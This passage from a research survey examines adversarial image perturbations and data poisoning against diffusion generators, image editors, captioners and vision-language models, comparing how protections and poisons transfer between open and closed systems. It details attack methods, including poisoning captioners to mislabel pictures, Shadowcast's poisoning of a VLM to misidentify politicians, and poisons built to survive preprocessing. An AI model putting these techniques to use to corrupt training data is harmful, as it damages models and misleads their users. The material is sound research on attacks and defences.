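| PhotoGuard | 72.6 | 80.2 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| AdvDM | 71.7 | 83.4 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Mist | 63.6 | 84.1 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
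| SDS | 58.6 | 81.7 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| BlurGuard | 74.3 | 85.2 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The old perturbations' FID is 84 to 101 percent of the matched score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 72 to 91 percent on FLUX.1. These percentages may mostly reflect the seven treatments rather than transfer, because the treatments alter a picture by themselves and even an unprotected one would score above zero. The comparison has no row for clean pictures that went through the same treatments. On FLUX.1, every old perturbation had a lower FID than the nearly harmless random noise in Salman and colleagues' experiment (82.57), though the models and pictures were different.

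A clean picture should deviate no more than a perturbed one, so the weakest method gives a rough limit for the missing row for clean pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the weakest is AdvDM, with an SSIM of 0.71. PhotoGuard, Mist and BlurGuard reached 0.46 to 0.48, as low as perturbations made on 3.5 itself, so at least some perturbations from 1.4 had a substantial effect there. On FLUX.1, all five old perturbations have an SSIM of about 0.8, compared with 0.67 or 0.68 for the matched ones, though three of the five are close to the matched scores on LPIPS. The effect on FLUX.1 is therefore probably small, but its size can't be determined without the row for clean pictures.

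The table is also little help in choosing an attack method, because the results differ between models. Mist has the highest FID of the old perturbations on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but ranks fourth on FLUX.1, where BlurGuard's lead over PhotoGuard nearly disappears.

For comparison, the same group tested perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses the same encoder. They reached 92 to 107 percent of the matched FID, and three of the five methods did better than their matched versions. Relative to those results, perturbations were slightly less effective on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and weaker still on FLUX.1.

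BlurGuard's coarser patterns may also help when the picture size changes. Kim and colleagues repeated their test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with pictures of 256 and 128 pixels per side. PhotoGuard's LPIPS effect fell from 0.27 at full size to 0.13 and then 0.07, while BlurGuard's fell from 0.32 to 0.27 and then 0.23. Kim and colleagues attribute the older methods' losses to the resampling, which fits the suspicion that enlarging the photos caused part of PhotoGuard's failure on SDXL.

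A little evidence also comes from fine-tuning. *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) introduced HAAD, a method for protecting pictures against fine-tuning. HAAD computes its perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 while training the middle block of the denoiser, where the model represents a picture's content most abstractly. Each step updates that block to fit the picture, then changes the picture to increase the model's error again.

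HAAD transfers well within the older family. Xu and colleagues measured damage with an image-quality score, counting higher values as worse. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 19.2 after fine-tuning on clean photos, 29.6 with perturbations made on 2.1 and 30.6 with perturbations made on 1.5. They also applied perturbations from 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3, whose transformer doesn't have that middle block. They report visible damage to faces and artworks, but they give only example pictures, not scores, and call the results "not yet conclusive". The perturbation budget was only 4/255, so a real effect would be notable. But pictures alone can't rule out that Stable Diffusion 3 learned those subjects badly for other reasons.

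### Perturbations computed on the new encoders

An attacker who can download FLUX can compute new perturbations for it instead of relying on old ones. In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) recomputed two encoder attacks, PhotoGuard and EditShield, on the encoders of FIBO-Edit and FLUX.2, the successor to FLUX.1. PhotoGuard pushes an image's latent towards that of a gray picture, and EditShield pushes it away from the original in any direction. An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, counted an edit as successful if it followed the instruction, kept the subject recognisable and had no serious flaws.

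The table shows the share of successful edits. For each method, Grebe and colleagues tried budgets from 4/255 to 32/255 and chose the one that best balanced protection and visibility, so the budgets differ between methods. They built VetoBench themselves. Half of its edits change something within the original scene, and the other half put the subject into a new one.

| Test set | FLUX.2, clean | PhotoGuard | EditShield | FIBO-Edit, clean | PhotoGuard | EditShield |
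|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyEdit | 79% | 10% (16/255) | 11% (8/255) | 57% | 33% (32/255) | 19% (32/255) |
| EditBench | 70% | 20% (12/255) | 14% (8/255) | 71% | 50% (32/255) | 34% (32/255) |
| VetoBench, same scene | 79% | 18% (12/255) | 6% (8/255) | 67% | 35% (32/255) | 11% (32/255) |
| VetoBench, new scene | 83% | 6% (12/255) | 5% (8/255) | 49% | 28% (32/255) | 25% (32/255) |

FLUX.2's newer encoder is clearly not immune. Human raters agreed, putting the success rate on AnyEdit at 67 percent for clean pictures and 9 percent for pictures perturbed with PhotoGuard. But these perturbations are easy to see. PhotoGuard's LPIPS distance on AnyEdit was 0.39, while Nightshade allows 0.07. At a budget of 4/255, which gave distances of 0.04 to 0.09, PhotoGuard lowered the success rate from 79 to 64 percent on AnyEdit and from 83 to 39 percent on VetoBench's new scenes. EditShield lowered these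 rates to 32 and 23 percent at a similar distance. A poisoner who stays within Nightshade's limit can still disturb FLUX.2's latents, though PhotoGuard is the better comparison because a poisoner also has to steer the latent somewhere specific.

Abdel Magid and colleagues got a much weaker result from PhotoGuard. They recomputed it on FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO-Edit with a budget of 12/255, and the share of successful edits hardly changed. On FLUX.1 Kontext it fell from 82 to 78 percent for portraits and stayed at 82 percent for full-body photos. Grebe and colleagues also found only a modest effect on FIBO-Edit at 12/255 (from 57 to 46 percent on AnyEdit). The two studies' results differ on FLUX, but Abdel Magid and colleagues tested FLUX.1 while Grebe and colleagues tested FLUX.2. The pictures, judges and search details also differed, so it is unclear whether FLUX.1's encoder is harder to attack.

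An edit can also succeed even if the perturbation moved the latent. In the full-body photos, PhotoGuard cut the similarity between the original faces and FIBO-Edit's edited ones from 0.84 to 0.46, yet the judge still accepted 81 percent of the edits. In FIBO-Edit's usual workflow, a vision-language model writes a structured description of the photo, which the denoiser receives as text. Grebe and colleagues suggest that this description gives the model an extra cue to the original. FIBO-Edit could therefore produce a normal-looking edit from a badly distorted latent, so its resistance to PhotoGuard is weaker evidence against a poison than the same result would be on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

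### Attacks on an editor's attention

The strongest protections for the new editors interfere with how the model copies from the user's photo, rather than targeting the encoder's output. FLUX.1 Kontext, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit all handle the photo as a set of reference tokens, next to the text tokens and the tokens of the new picture, called the canvas. The canvas starts as noise and copies information from the reference through attention. Three recent methods disrupt this copying in different ways.

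DeContext (2025) reduces the canvas's attention to the reference so that the edit doesn't preserve the person in the photo. Abdel Magid and colleagues argue that this can help the model carry out the instruction, because a canvas token's attention weights add up to 1 and any weight taken from the reference goes to the prompt and the canvas. DeContext also averages this attention over all tokens. In one full-body photo, the face covered only 49 of 1,024 tokens, so the search could lower the average mainly by reducing attention to the background.

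They tested the idea by setting the attention weights by hand in FLUX.1 Kontext. With no attention to the reference, the model still produced plausible pictures that followed the prompt. With all attention on the reference in the first several blocks, it reproduced its input, even a plain black picture. Their protection, Copying-as-Defense, searches for a perturbation with the same effect by minimising the average of (1 − m)² over the canvas tokens in the early blocks, where m is the share of a canvas token's attention that goes to the reference.

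The table shows the share of successful edits at 12/255, as judged by another AI model. Diff-PGD is a denoiser attack because it raises the editor's error in reproducing a clean edit from the protected photo.

| Method | FLUX.1 Kontext, portraits | FLUX.1 Kontext, full body | FIBO-Edit, portraits | FIBO-Edit, full body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| PhotoGuard | 78% | 82% | 82% | 81% |
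| Diff-PGD | 52% | 44% | 53% | 48% |
| DeContext | 21% | 25% | 60% | 66% |
| Copying-as-Defense | 16% | 5% | 18% | 56% |

VETO, the method of Grebe and colleagues, spreads the attention between canvas and reference as evenly as possible, in both directions. It maximises the entropy of the weights A between the two sets of tokens:

H = −Σ A · ln A

Suppose a canvas token gives 0.4 of its attention to four reference tokens. If it gives each of them 0.1, H is about 0.92. If it gives one of them 0.37 and the others 0.01 each, H is about 0.51. With the even spread, the canvas token receives a blur of the whole reference instead of the relevant details. H also rises with the total weight on the reference over most of its range, so VETO tends to increase that total, while DeContext reduces it. On FLUX.2, at a budget of 4/255, VETO reduced successful edits on VetoBench from 81 to 3 percent, with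 an LPIPS distance of 0.05. On FIBO-Edit, reducing them to 10 percent required a budget of 12/255, with a distance of 0.25.

These results don't apply directly to poisoning. When a text-to-image model trains on a captioned picture, it has no reference tokens. The poisoned picture is itself the canvas, which the model learns to reconstruct. A perturbation that disrupts copying from reference to canvas has no such copying to disrupt here, so the encoder attacks are the relevant evidence.

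### One perturbation for a family of models

Grebe and colleagues did test whether one perturbation works on several models. They computed VETO on a version of FLUX.2 with its weights rounded to 4 bits, at 4/255, and tested the same 300 protected pictures on four other versions.

| FLUX.2 version | Difference from the surrogate | Successful edits, clean | Successful edits, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
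| dev, 4-bit | none | 81% | 3% |
| dev | full precision | 77% | 6% |
| Turbo | small set of added weights from distillation | 77% | 4% |
| Berthe-Morisot | small set of added weights for a painting style | 67% | 1% |
| Klein-4B | separate, smaller model | 70% | 4% |

The protection carries over almost perfectly, but the models have a lot in common. The full-precision, Turbo and style versions use the surrogate's denoiser with rounding removed or a few weights added, and such changes normally don't affect the image encoder. Klein-4B is more interesting because, as Grebe and colleagues point out, it is not a direct descendant of the surrogate. Its denoiser has different weights, so the effect must come from something the family shares, most likely the image encoder. VETO's search on FLUX.2 also uses only the first block of the transformer, so the perturbation depends little on the rest of the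 denoiser. If Klein-4B uses the same encoder, this is the same kind of transfer as from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.1, and is little evidence of whether the protection would work on a model from another developer.

For that case, Grebe and colleagues computed one perturbation on FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit together. In each round they calculated the pixel changes that would disturb each editor, scaled the two sets to the same average size so that the editor with larger gradients would not dominate, and applied their mean. With 200 rounds at a budget of 12/255, the share of successful edits on VetoBench fell from 81 percent for clean pictures to 1.67 percent on FLUX.2, and from 58 to 7.67 percent on FIBO-Edit. A perturbation made for FIBO-Edit alone at the same budget allowed 10 percent, so covering FLUX.2 as well did not weaken the protection on FIBO-Edit. At 8/255, FIBO-Edit still completed about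 a fifth of the edits. Doubling the rounds to 400 made no clear difference at either budget.

The joint perturbation shows that one small change to a picture can disturb two very different editors at once. It was computed with access to both, so it is not evidence of transfer to a third editor. Still, computing a perturbation on several models is the obvious strategy for a poisoner who isn't sure which autoencoder the target uses.

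Even a perturbation made for the right model can fail if somebody processes the picture first. When Grebe and colleagues shrank VETO's pictures to 83 percent of their size and enlarged them again, FLUX.2 completed 93 percent as many edits as with clean pictures. After JPEG compression, it completed 99 percent as many. When the search for a perturbation included random crops, resizing, rotation and compression, these figures fell to 9 percent after resizing and 49 percent after compression, at 8/255 and with an LPIPS distance of 0.19. Resizing and compression are ordinary steps in preparing scraped pictures for training, so a poisoner would also need to include them in the search, and would probably have to accept a more visible perturbation.

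Encoder attacks do run fast. Abdel Magid and colleagues needed about half a minute per picture for PhotoGuard on FLUX.1 Kontext, compared with 11 to 17 minutes for the methods that use the transformer. At that speed, 200 pictures would take under two hours, so an attacker who knows that a target uses FLUX's encoder has little reason to reuse perturbations made against Stable Diffusion 1.4. Whether those older perturbations still work matters mainly for pictures that are already online, which their owners can't update once a scraper has copied them, and for targets whose encoder the attacker can't identify.

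## Closed commercial systems: captioners, fine-tuning services and generators

An attacker can download FLUX's image encoder and use it to compute a perturbation, but OpenAI, Google and xAI don't release the weights of their image models. Outsiders can still run some experiments on closed systems by sending a picture to a captioning service and reading the caption, uploading pictures to a service that fine-tunes a model on them, or asking an image editor to change a photo.

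Outside researchers cannot run the base-model training that a poison is meant to corrupt. Someone who posts 200 poisoned dog photos doesn't know whether a scraper collected them, whether a filter removed them, or which captions they were given. If the company's next model generates odd-looking dogs, nobody outside the company can trace the fault to those photos.

### What providers disclose

Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, searched the documentation of 13 text-to-image models, the newest from October 2024, to find where their training pictures and captions came from. They found no concrete information for SDXL, FLUX and Lumina-T2X. Nine of the other ten trained at least partly on pictures from the internet. Since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, every documented model has trained on captions from a vision-language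 model, a network that takes pictures and text and answers in text. OpenAI and Google used their own captioners, while the other developers used public ones.

An attacker may therefore know one half of a training pipeline but not the other. Anyone can download the image encoders of SDXL and FLUX, but their documentation doesn't explain where the captions came from. For commercial editors, outsiders know neither half. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (June 2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok using no information about them except their terms of use. In their view, outsiders can't make any claims about the architecture of these models. An attacker can't even be sure that the models have an autoencoder.

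### Poisoning the captions

A developer who rewrites captions defeats the simplest kind of poison, a cat photo labelled "a dog", because the new caption is correct. Nightshade's images still work after recaptioning. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that fools the captioner, which they call adversarial mislabeling. The attacker posts a cat photo altered so that the captioner describes a dog. The developer's software then pairs the cat photo with a dog caption, and the model learns to draw cats for "dog".

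The perturbation only has to fool the captioner, so the generator's image encoder hardly matters, as with any wrongly captioned picture. Wu and colleagues, including Shan, argue that this is an advantage over poisons like Nightshade, which they expect to have little effect on models other than the surrogate. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the transfer rates of 72 to 90 percent that the Nightshade paper reports.

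The search is another encoder attack with a budget of 16/255, this time on the captioner's image encoder. Wu and colleagues tested it on three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. An attempt succeeded only if the caption named the dog, did not mention the cat, and matched the dog photo better than the cat photo according to CLIP. When they computed the perturbation on the captioner itself, 89 to 93 percent of attempts succeeded on a collection of detailed photographs. The rate was 71 to 73 percent on pictures from LAION, perhaps because many of them show one object on a plain background, with less detail to hide a change in.

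Fewer than 1 percent of these perturbations fooled a captioner other than the surrogate. When Wu and colleagues computed each perturbation on eight open image encoders at once, all from the CLIP family or close relatives, the rate rose sharply.

| Captioner | Perturbation made on the captioner itself | Perturbation made on eight open encoders |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 89% | 73% |
| BLIP-3 | 93% | 81% |
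| CogVLM | 91% | 19% |
| Microsoft Azure AI | not possible | 42% |
| Google Vertex AI | not possible | 45% |

The two columns are not quite comparable because the first averages 25 pairs of concepts, such as cat and statue, while the second covers only four pairs, which Wu and colleagues had picked earlier because they were the easiest to mislabel. The commercial rates for an average pair are therefore probably lower than 42 and 45 percent.

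LLaVA's result may also overstate how well the poisons transfer. Its image encoder is one of OpenAI's CLIP models, and the eight surrogates included all four OpenAI variants that Wu and colleagues list, so the test was less black-box than it appears. Wu and colleagues attribute the low rate on CogVLM to an encoder that differs more from the surrogates. The Microsoft and Google captioners fall between these cases, but nobody outside the companies knows which encoders they use.

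The commercial captions also matched the dog photo less closely. Wu and colleagues measured how well the caption of the altered cat photo fitted the dog photo, as a percentage of how well the dog photo's own caption fitted it. The figure was 67 percent for Microsoft and 58 percent for Google, compared with 94 to 97 percent when they attacked an open captioner directly on the same kind of pictures.

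An attacker can make up for a success rate below half by making more attempts. At 42 to 45 percent, getting 125 mislabelled pictures takes about 280 to 300 attempts. A failed attempt gives the developer a cat photo with a caption about a cat, which doesn't strengthen the model's idea of a dog. A failed Nightshade poison is worse for the attacker because it helps the model learn the concept under attack.

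### From wrong captions to a poisoned generator

To measure the damage, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three open generators on 12,500 captioned pictures. These included 125 mislabelled pictures for each of 25 concepts, with captions by CogVLM. They scored the generators with CLIP, as in the Nightshade experiments. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 9 percent.

| Generator | Pictures that CogVLM mislabelled | Ordinary pictures with wrong captions |
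|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

The same set of pictures worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX, although the models have different autoencoders and FLUX uses a transformer as its denoiser. This is expected if the poison's harm comes from how pictures are paired with text. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the altered pictures did more damage than ordinary pictures with wrong captions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the perturbation raises the training loss and so causes larger updates, but the advantage nearly disappears on SDXL and FLUX.

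The experiment favored the attacker in two ways. All 125 pictures had already fooled the captioner, and the poisons made up a quarter of the training data. With fewer poisons, the success rate was still 58 percent for 25 pictures per concept and 82 percent for 50, but the training set stayed small. Wu and colleagues also trained one Stable Diffusion 1.5 model from scratch on about 500,000 pictures, with 500 poisons for each of the 25 concepts. Poisons made up only 2.5 percent of the data, and the success rate was 97 percent.

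For the commercial captioners, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1, one on pictures that Microsoft's service had mislabelled and one on pictures that Google's had. The success rates were 82 and 73 percent. These rates don't measure the chance of poisoning a commercial image model, because only the captioners were commercial. The researchers trained the open generator themselves and left out the pictures that had failed to fool the captioners.

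It is unknown whether any company uses these captioning services to prepare training data for a large generator, or whether Google's public service resembles the in-house captioner used for its own image models. Wu and colleagues sent their findings to both companies. Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact.

### Can a developer catch the wrong captions?

An alignment filter, as in the Nightshade tests, removed every poison made with perturbations from one captioner, at a setting that also removed 5 percent of clean pairs. Compressing the pictures as JPEGs before captioning also reduced mislabeling to zero. But when the attacker accounted for both defences while searching for perturbations, 89 percent of the pictures still fooled the captioner after compression, and the filter caught only 6 percent.

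The filter removed only 13 percent of the perturbations made on eight encoders, though these involved no such planning. Wu and colleagues credit the search method, which looks for solutions that hold up under small changes. It may also help that the filter is itself a CLIP model and the perturbations were computed on CLIP models, so the filter probably detects the same dog as the captioner.

A developer can also run several captioners and choose among their captions, as Nvidia does for its SANA model. Wu and colleagues tested this with three captioners. When the system always kept the caption that CLIP scored highest, 99 percent of the altered pictures were miscaptioned, because the attacker had raised the CLIP score of the wrong caption. When the choice was more random, the rate fell to 38 percent, but the poisoned generator still failed on 60 percent of pictures. Cleaning all pictures with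 a diffusion model cut miscaptioning to 1.7 percent, but it also worsened the captions of ordinary pictures and took 26 days for 50,000 pictures on one graphics card.

A change in how developers build generators could hinder the attack more than these defences do. The model by Tong and colleagues encodes its training pictures with SigLIP-2, a relative of the encoders that captioners use, and one of the attack's eight surrogates was a SigLIP model. If a perturbation makes both SigLIP-2 and the captioner represent a cat photo as a dog, the generator receives a dog-like latent with a caption about a dog, which is close to a correct training example. This is a prediction from how the parts work, because Wu and colleagues tested only generators whose autoencoders learned to reconstruct pictures.

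### Other attacks on vision-language models

Captioners also learn from collected data, so an attacker could poison the captioner itself. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this on open vision-language models in *Shadowcast*. They altered photos of Joe Biden so that the model's image encoder gave them features like those of Donald Trump, then paired them with accurate texts about Biden. A model trained on these pairs learns to connect Trump's features with Biden's name. Mixing 50 such pairs with 3,500 clean ones made the model misname Trump in more than 95 percent of test photos when the surrogate and target were both LLaVA-1.5.

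They then made the poisons on InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 and trained LLaVA-1.5 on them. These models have different image encoders and language models. The attack became weaker but generally still worked, and adding more poisons usually made it stronger. The exception was when they tried to make the model describe junk food as healthy, where adding more MiniGPT-v2 poisons did not steadily strengthen the attack. They did not test any commercial models.

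In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested commercial models, but only by showing them finished pictures. They trained a network to turn any target picture into a faint pattern that can be laid over an unrelated photo to make a vision-language model treat the photo as the target. They showed 100 such photos to Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini and asked whether a text describing the target was highly relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant to the photo. Gemini rated the text at least partially relevant in 31 percent of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 38 percent.

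Two older attacks scored between 0 and 2 percent in the same test, so the models rarely approved a mismatched text by accident. But the test was easier for the attacker than getting a captioner to write something false unprompted, because the question included the false description and allowed a partial match. Both models are from 2024 and now out of date. AnyAttack's results for Claude and Microsoft Copilot are only example replies.

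*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes a newer attack with a much higher success rate, but it is weaker evidence about closed systems. The attack changes 7 of the 577 small squares into which the captioner BLIP divides a picture, and BLIP then writes a caption of the attacker's choice in 94 to 96 percent of cases. The same altered squares work on any picture. However, Parekh had full access to BLIP, an open model from 2022, and the altered squares are visible because the attack doesn't limit how much each pixel may change. Parekh's warning about deployed captioners is an inference from this one model.

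### A commercial fine-tuning service

A fine-tuning service comes closest to letting outsiders train a closed model on perturbed pictures. Around the first half of 2023, Shan's team tested the style protection Glaze on scenario.gg, a website that trains a model on a user's pictures and then generates new ones in the same style. The team uploaded works by four living and 19 historical artists, with and without Glaze, which changed each picture by an LPIPS distance of at most 0.05. Other artists then compared the service's imitations with real works and rated whether the protection had succeeded.

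Without Glaze, raters judged the protection successful 6 percent of the time for living artists and 7 percent for historical artists, so the commercial service could copy styles well. With Glaze, the figures were 92.5 and 92.1 percent, only slightly below the 94.3 and 93.3 percent in the team's own experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Shan writes that scenario.gg's model is unknown, but elsewhere in the dissertation cites the service among the products that Stable Diffusion made possible. If scenario.gg ran on Stable Diffusion in 2023, its image encoder was the one used to compute Glaze's perturbations, or one very close to it.

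The high score can't settle this, because Glaze scored almost as well when the encoders didn't match. The team computed perturbations on two autoencoders designed differently from the one in the mimic's model, and the protection succeeded in 91.3 and 90.2 percent of ratings, compared with 93.5 percent for a matching encoder. Artists could also rate a protection successful simply because the imitation was bad, even if the style hadn't moved in any particular direction.

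All the pictures in the upload were protected, which a poisoner can't expect of a base model's training data. In local experiments, Glaze still scored 87 percent when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected, far better than Anti-DreamBooth did on faces, but Shan did not repeat that test on the service. The service result is also more than three years old, and a newer model there would be a different target.

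### An online upscaler

Someone who wants to copy a style can clean the pictures before training. A common method adds some noise and then uses a diffusion-based upscaler, which removes the noise and often the perturbation with it. *StyleGuard* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that this completely undid Glaze's effect on precision, the share of the imitations that resemble the work of a model trained on clean pictures. Precision was 0.60 without protection, 0.15 with Glaze, and 0.60 again after upscaling.

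Their own protection, StyleGuard, searches for changes that an open upscaler will amplify. It also shifts the average and spread of the picture's features in several encoders, because these statistics carry much of what people perceive as style. Precision stayed at 0.00 after they cleaned the pictures with a different open upscaler that the search had not used.

StyleGuard did worse against Finegrain Image Enhancer, an online upscaler that Li and colleagues treated as a black box. Imitations made from protected pictures looked more like Van Gogh's work when the pictures had first gone through this tool, although they were still not as good as imitations made from clean pictures. Li and colleagues show this only with example images, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that StyleGuard is less effective against commercial upscalers. It had succeeded against an unfamiliar open upscaler,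 so tests on open upscalers can make a perturbation look more durable than it is.

Their SDXL results also differ from those for faces. They computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, then used LoRA to fine-tune SDXL on the protected paintings. Precision fell from 0.72 for clean paintings to 0.28 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.00 with StyleGuard. In Park and colleagues' face experiment, Anti-DreamBooth had no effect on SDXL. Copying a painter's style may be easier to disrupt than copying a face, or precision may be more sensitive to a general loss of quality. An attacker who uses open models to predict how a closed one will behave has to match the task as well as the model.

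### Commercial image editors

Nasery and colleagues tested existing protections against image editing, including PhotoGuard, on GPT-image-2, Gemini-3.1-flash-image and Grok-imagine-image, and found very low success rates on all three. This is the most direct evidence that perturbations made on open models rarely work on current closed generators.

The failure may occur because the image encoder is too different from the surrogate's, because the service resizes and compresses each upload before the model receives it, or because the editor has another source of information about the photo, as FIBO-Edit does. Nobody outside the companies can tell which of these causes apply. Perturbations from Stable Diffusion 1.5 work well on 2.1, so Nasery and colleagues' claim that such perturbations do not transfer between diffusion models at all is too strong.

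Computing a perturbation on the closed editor itself is hardly practical. Without access to the weights, the search has to estimate the effect of each change from the editor's outputs. Nasery and colleagues estimate that this takes thousands of requests and more than 50 dollars per picture, with each request taking 15 to 30 seconds. A poisoner wouldn't have this option, because a base model can't be queried while it is being trained.

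Nasery and colleagues' own method, Mirage, targets the check that commercial editors run on uploads for prohibited content, such as graphic violence, rather than the image generator. It alters a harmless photo so that the check mistakes it for prohibited content and the service refuses the request, whatever the prompt. They computed the change on a group of open image-text encoders and moderation models, and it succeeded more than 88 percent of the time on each of the three services. Most of the effect survived ordinary image processing, but they describe protection against a determined person with open cleaning models as an unsolved problem.

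A refused picture never reaches the generator's image encoder, so a refusal is not evidence of how the perturbation would affect that encoder. It does show that perturbations made on open image-text encoders can mislead closed systems that were current in 2026. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect on commercial captioners in 2025. In both cases the misled network was one that recognises what a picture shows, and the evidence for transfer to closed systems is much stronger for such networks than for the encoders inside image generators.

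Mirage's perturbation would also make a poor poison, because a company that screens its training data with a similar check would discard the picture before training. That might suit an artist who wants to stay out of the dataset, but a poisoner needs the picture to be included. It is unknown whether companies screen training pictures with the same classifiers they use on uploads. Nasery and colleagues did not test Midjourney's or Adobe's models.

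A provider could answer much of this without revealing its model. It could run published Nightshade or PhotoGuard images through its image encoder and report whether they shift the latents more than random noise does. It could also report how often its captioner mislabels the images from Wu and colleagues. Neither test requires training. If the Nightshade or PhotoGuard images shift the latents no more than random noise does, that would be good evidence that those perturbations are harmless to the model.

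## One poison for several autoencoders, and why transfer fails

An attacker who can't find out which autoencoder a closed model uses can compute one perturbation on several and hope that the model uses one of them or a similar one. Grebe and colleagues' joint perturbation disturbed both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, but those were the two editors they had computed it on. It is less clear how such a perturbation affects an autoencoder that the attacker left out.

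Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *RAPID*. They consider an image-generation service whose competitors train a substitute model on its pictures. The service wants to make the substitute worse by altering the pictures so faintly that customers don't mind. The altered pictures are image poisons, but the service doesn't need them to make the substitute draw anything in particular.

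### How RAPID alters a service's pictures

Computing a separate perturbation for every picture would be too slow for an online service, because an attack like PhotoGuard took about two minutes per picture at 1,024 pixels per side. RAPID builds the perturbation into the service's own decoder instead. The company retrains the decoder once, and every picture the decoder produces after that already contains the perturbation.

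Let x be the picture from the normal decoder and x′ the picture from the altered one, and let E and D be the encoder and decoder of a surrogate autoencoder. The company adjusts the altered decoder's weights to

minimise 1000 · V − (10/11) · ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² − (1/11) · C

V measures how far the visible change exceeds a set limit. The middle term is an untargeted attack on the encoder, because it only pushes the latent away from its original position. C is the colour difference between x and D(E(x′)), the surrogate's reconstruction of the altered image.

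Wang and colleagues added C because a large shift in the latent can do little visible damage. Without C, the latents moved further (115 versus 104 on the paper's scale), but the surrogate's reconstructions differed less from the originals (an LPIPS distance of 0.14 versus 0.21). Measuring only how far a latent moves can therefore overstate a perturbation's effect.

In the main experiment, the transformer model PixArt stood in for the service. Wang and colleagues collected its pictures for 500 prompts and used LoRA to fine-tune the substitute model, SSD, a compressed version of SDXL. They rated the results with QAlign, an automatic quality score where higher is better. On animal faces, SSD scored 4.63 before fine-tuning, 3.10 after fine-tuning on normal PixArt pictures and 1.59 after fine-tuning on altered ones. The alteration had an LPIPS distance of about 0.04, within Nightshade's limit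 of 0.07. When only one picture in five was altered, the score was 2.54, so some of the damage remains when altered pictures are mixed with normal ones. However, a fifth is far more of a base model's training data than a poisoner could expect to alter.

The surrogate in this experiment appears to have been SSD's own autoencoder, so the autoencoders matched. The effect was smaller when the competitor fine-tuned PixArt (from 3.27 to 2.74) or SDXL (from 4.31 to 3.45). SSD descends from SDXL and probably has the same autoencoder, so something else, perhaps SDXL's larger denoiser, must also matter.

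### Several surrogate autoencoders

Wang and colleagues report that a perturbation made on one surrogate has a limited effect on a substitute model whose autoencoder belongs to a distant family. In their view, each autoencoder smooths and rebuilds a picture in its own way, so a distortion that appears in one may not appear in another.

To widen the effect, they trained the altered decoder against several surrogate autoencoders at once and kept the other settings the same. They then fine-tuned two substitutes, SSD and FLUX.2 klein, on the same altered PixArt pictures of animal faces. FLUX.2 klein is a small model from the FLUX.2 family, with a much newer autoencoder. Both substitutes produced visibly damaged pictures. FLUX.2 klein's had distorted structure and coloured artefacts in the background, and SSD's had worse distortion and shifted colours.

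The evidence for this is a set of example pictures without scores. Wang and colleagues show no FLUX.2 klein model trained on pictures altered with a single surrogate, and they don't name the surrogate autoencoders. If FLUX.2's autoencoder was among them, the result resembles that of Grebe and colleagues' joint perturbation and doesn't show whether a poison works on unfamiliar encoders. If it wasn't, the result is a rare sign that a poison can work on a modern encoder the attacker never used.

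In another test, they passed the altered pictures through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 before fine-tuning SSD, as a competitor might do to clean them. The score rose from 1.59 to 2.39, recovering about half of the gap to the clean score of 3.10. The perturbation, made on a single surrogate, therefore partly survived processing by a different autoencoder.

Wang and colleagues also argue that covering several autoencoders is practical, because the many text-to-image models use only a few autoencoders or closely related families of them. An attacker with one representative of each family would then cover most plausible targets.

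The toy encoder from earlier gives an idea of how much a poison weakens when it targets two encoders. A perturbation of 0.06 per pixel moved its latent by 0.6. Suppose a second encoder's weights have the same sign as the first's on 50 of the 100 pixels. The attacker can push both latents up by changing those 50, but any change to the other 50 that pushes one latent up pushes the other down. Those pixels don't help an attacker who wants to move both latents equally, so each latent moves by only 0.3, half as far as before.

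This does not help against a third encoder unless the encoders have something in common. Suppose every encoder has the same pattern of signs, except that each has the sign flipped at its own random quarter of the pixels. Two such encoders agree on about 62 pixels, so a perturbation made on one moves the other by only 0.15. An attacker with many of these encoders can average out their individual differences, recover the common pattern and move an unfamiliar encoder by 0.3. Adding surrogates can therefore double the effect on an unfamiliar encoder, but only if real autoencoders resemble one another in this way.

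### Earlier protections with several surrogates

Earlier fine-tuning protections also used several surrogates, but not several autoencoders. In *MetaCloak*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) worried that a perturbation made on one model fits that model's particular course of training too closely. They therefore fine-tuned five copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a person's clean photos, stopping each at a different point. In each of 4,000 rounds, they picked a copy, trained it briefly on the perturbed photos, and then changed the photos to raise that copy's error, within a budget of 11/255. Before computing the error, they randomly transformed the photos, for example by blurring or cropping them.

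When the person fine-tuning the model also blurred and resized the photos, a face detector's average confidence in the generated pictures was 0.88 if the poison was made with neither the pool of surrogate copies nor the random transformations. It fell to 0.79 with the pool alone, 0.52 with the transformations alone, and 0.43 with both. Preparing for blurring and resizing helped much more than the extra surrogates did.

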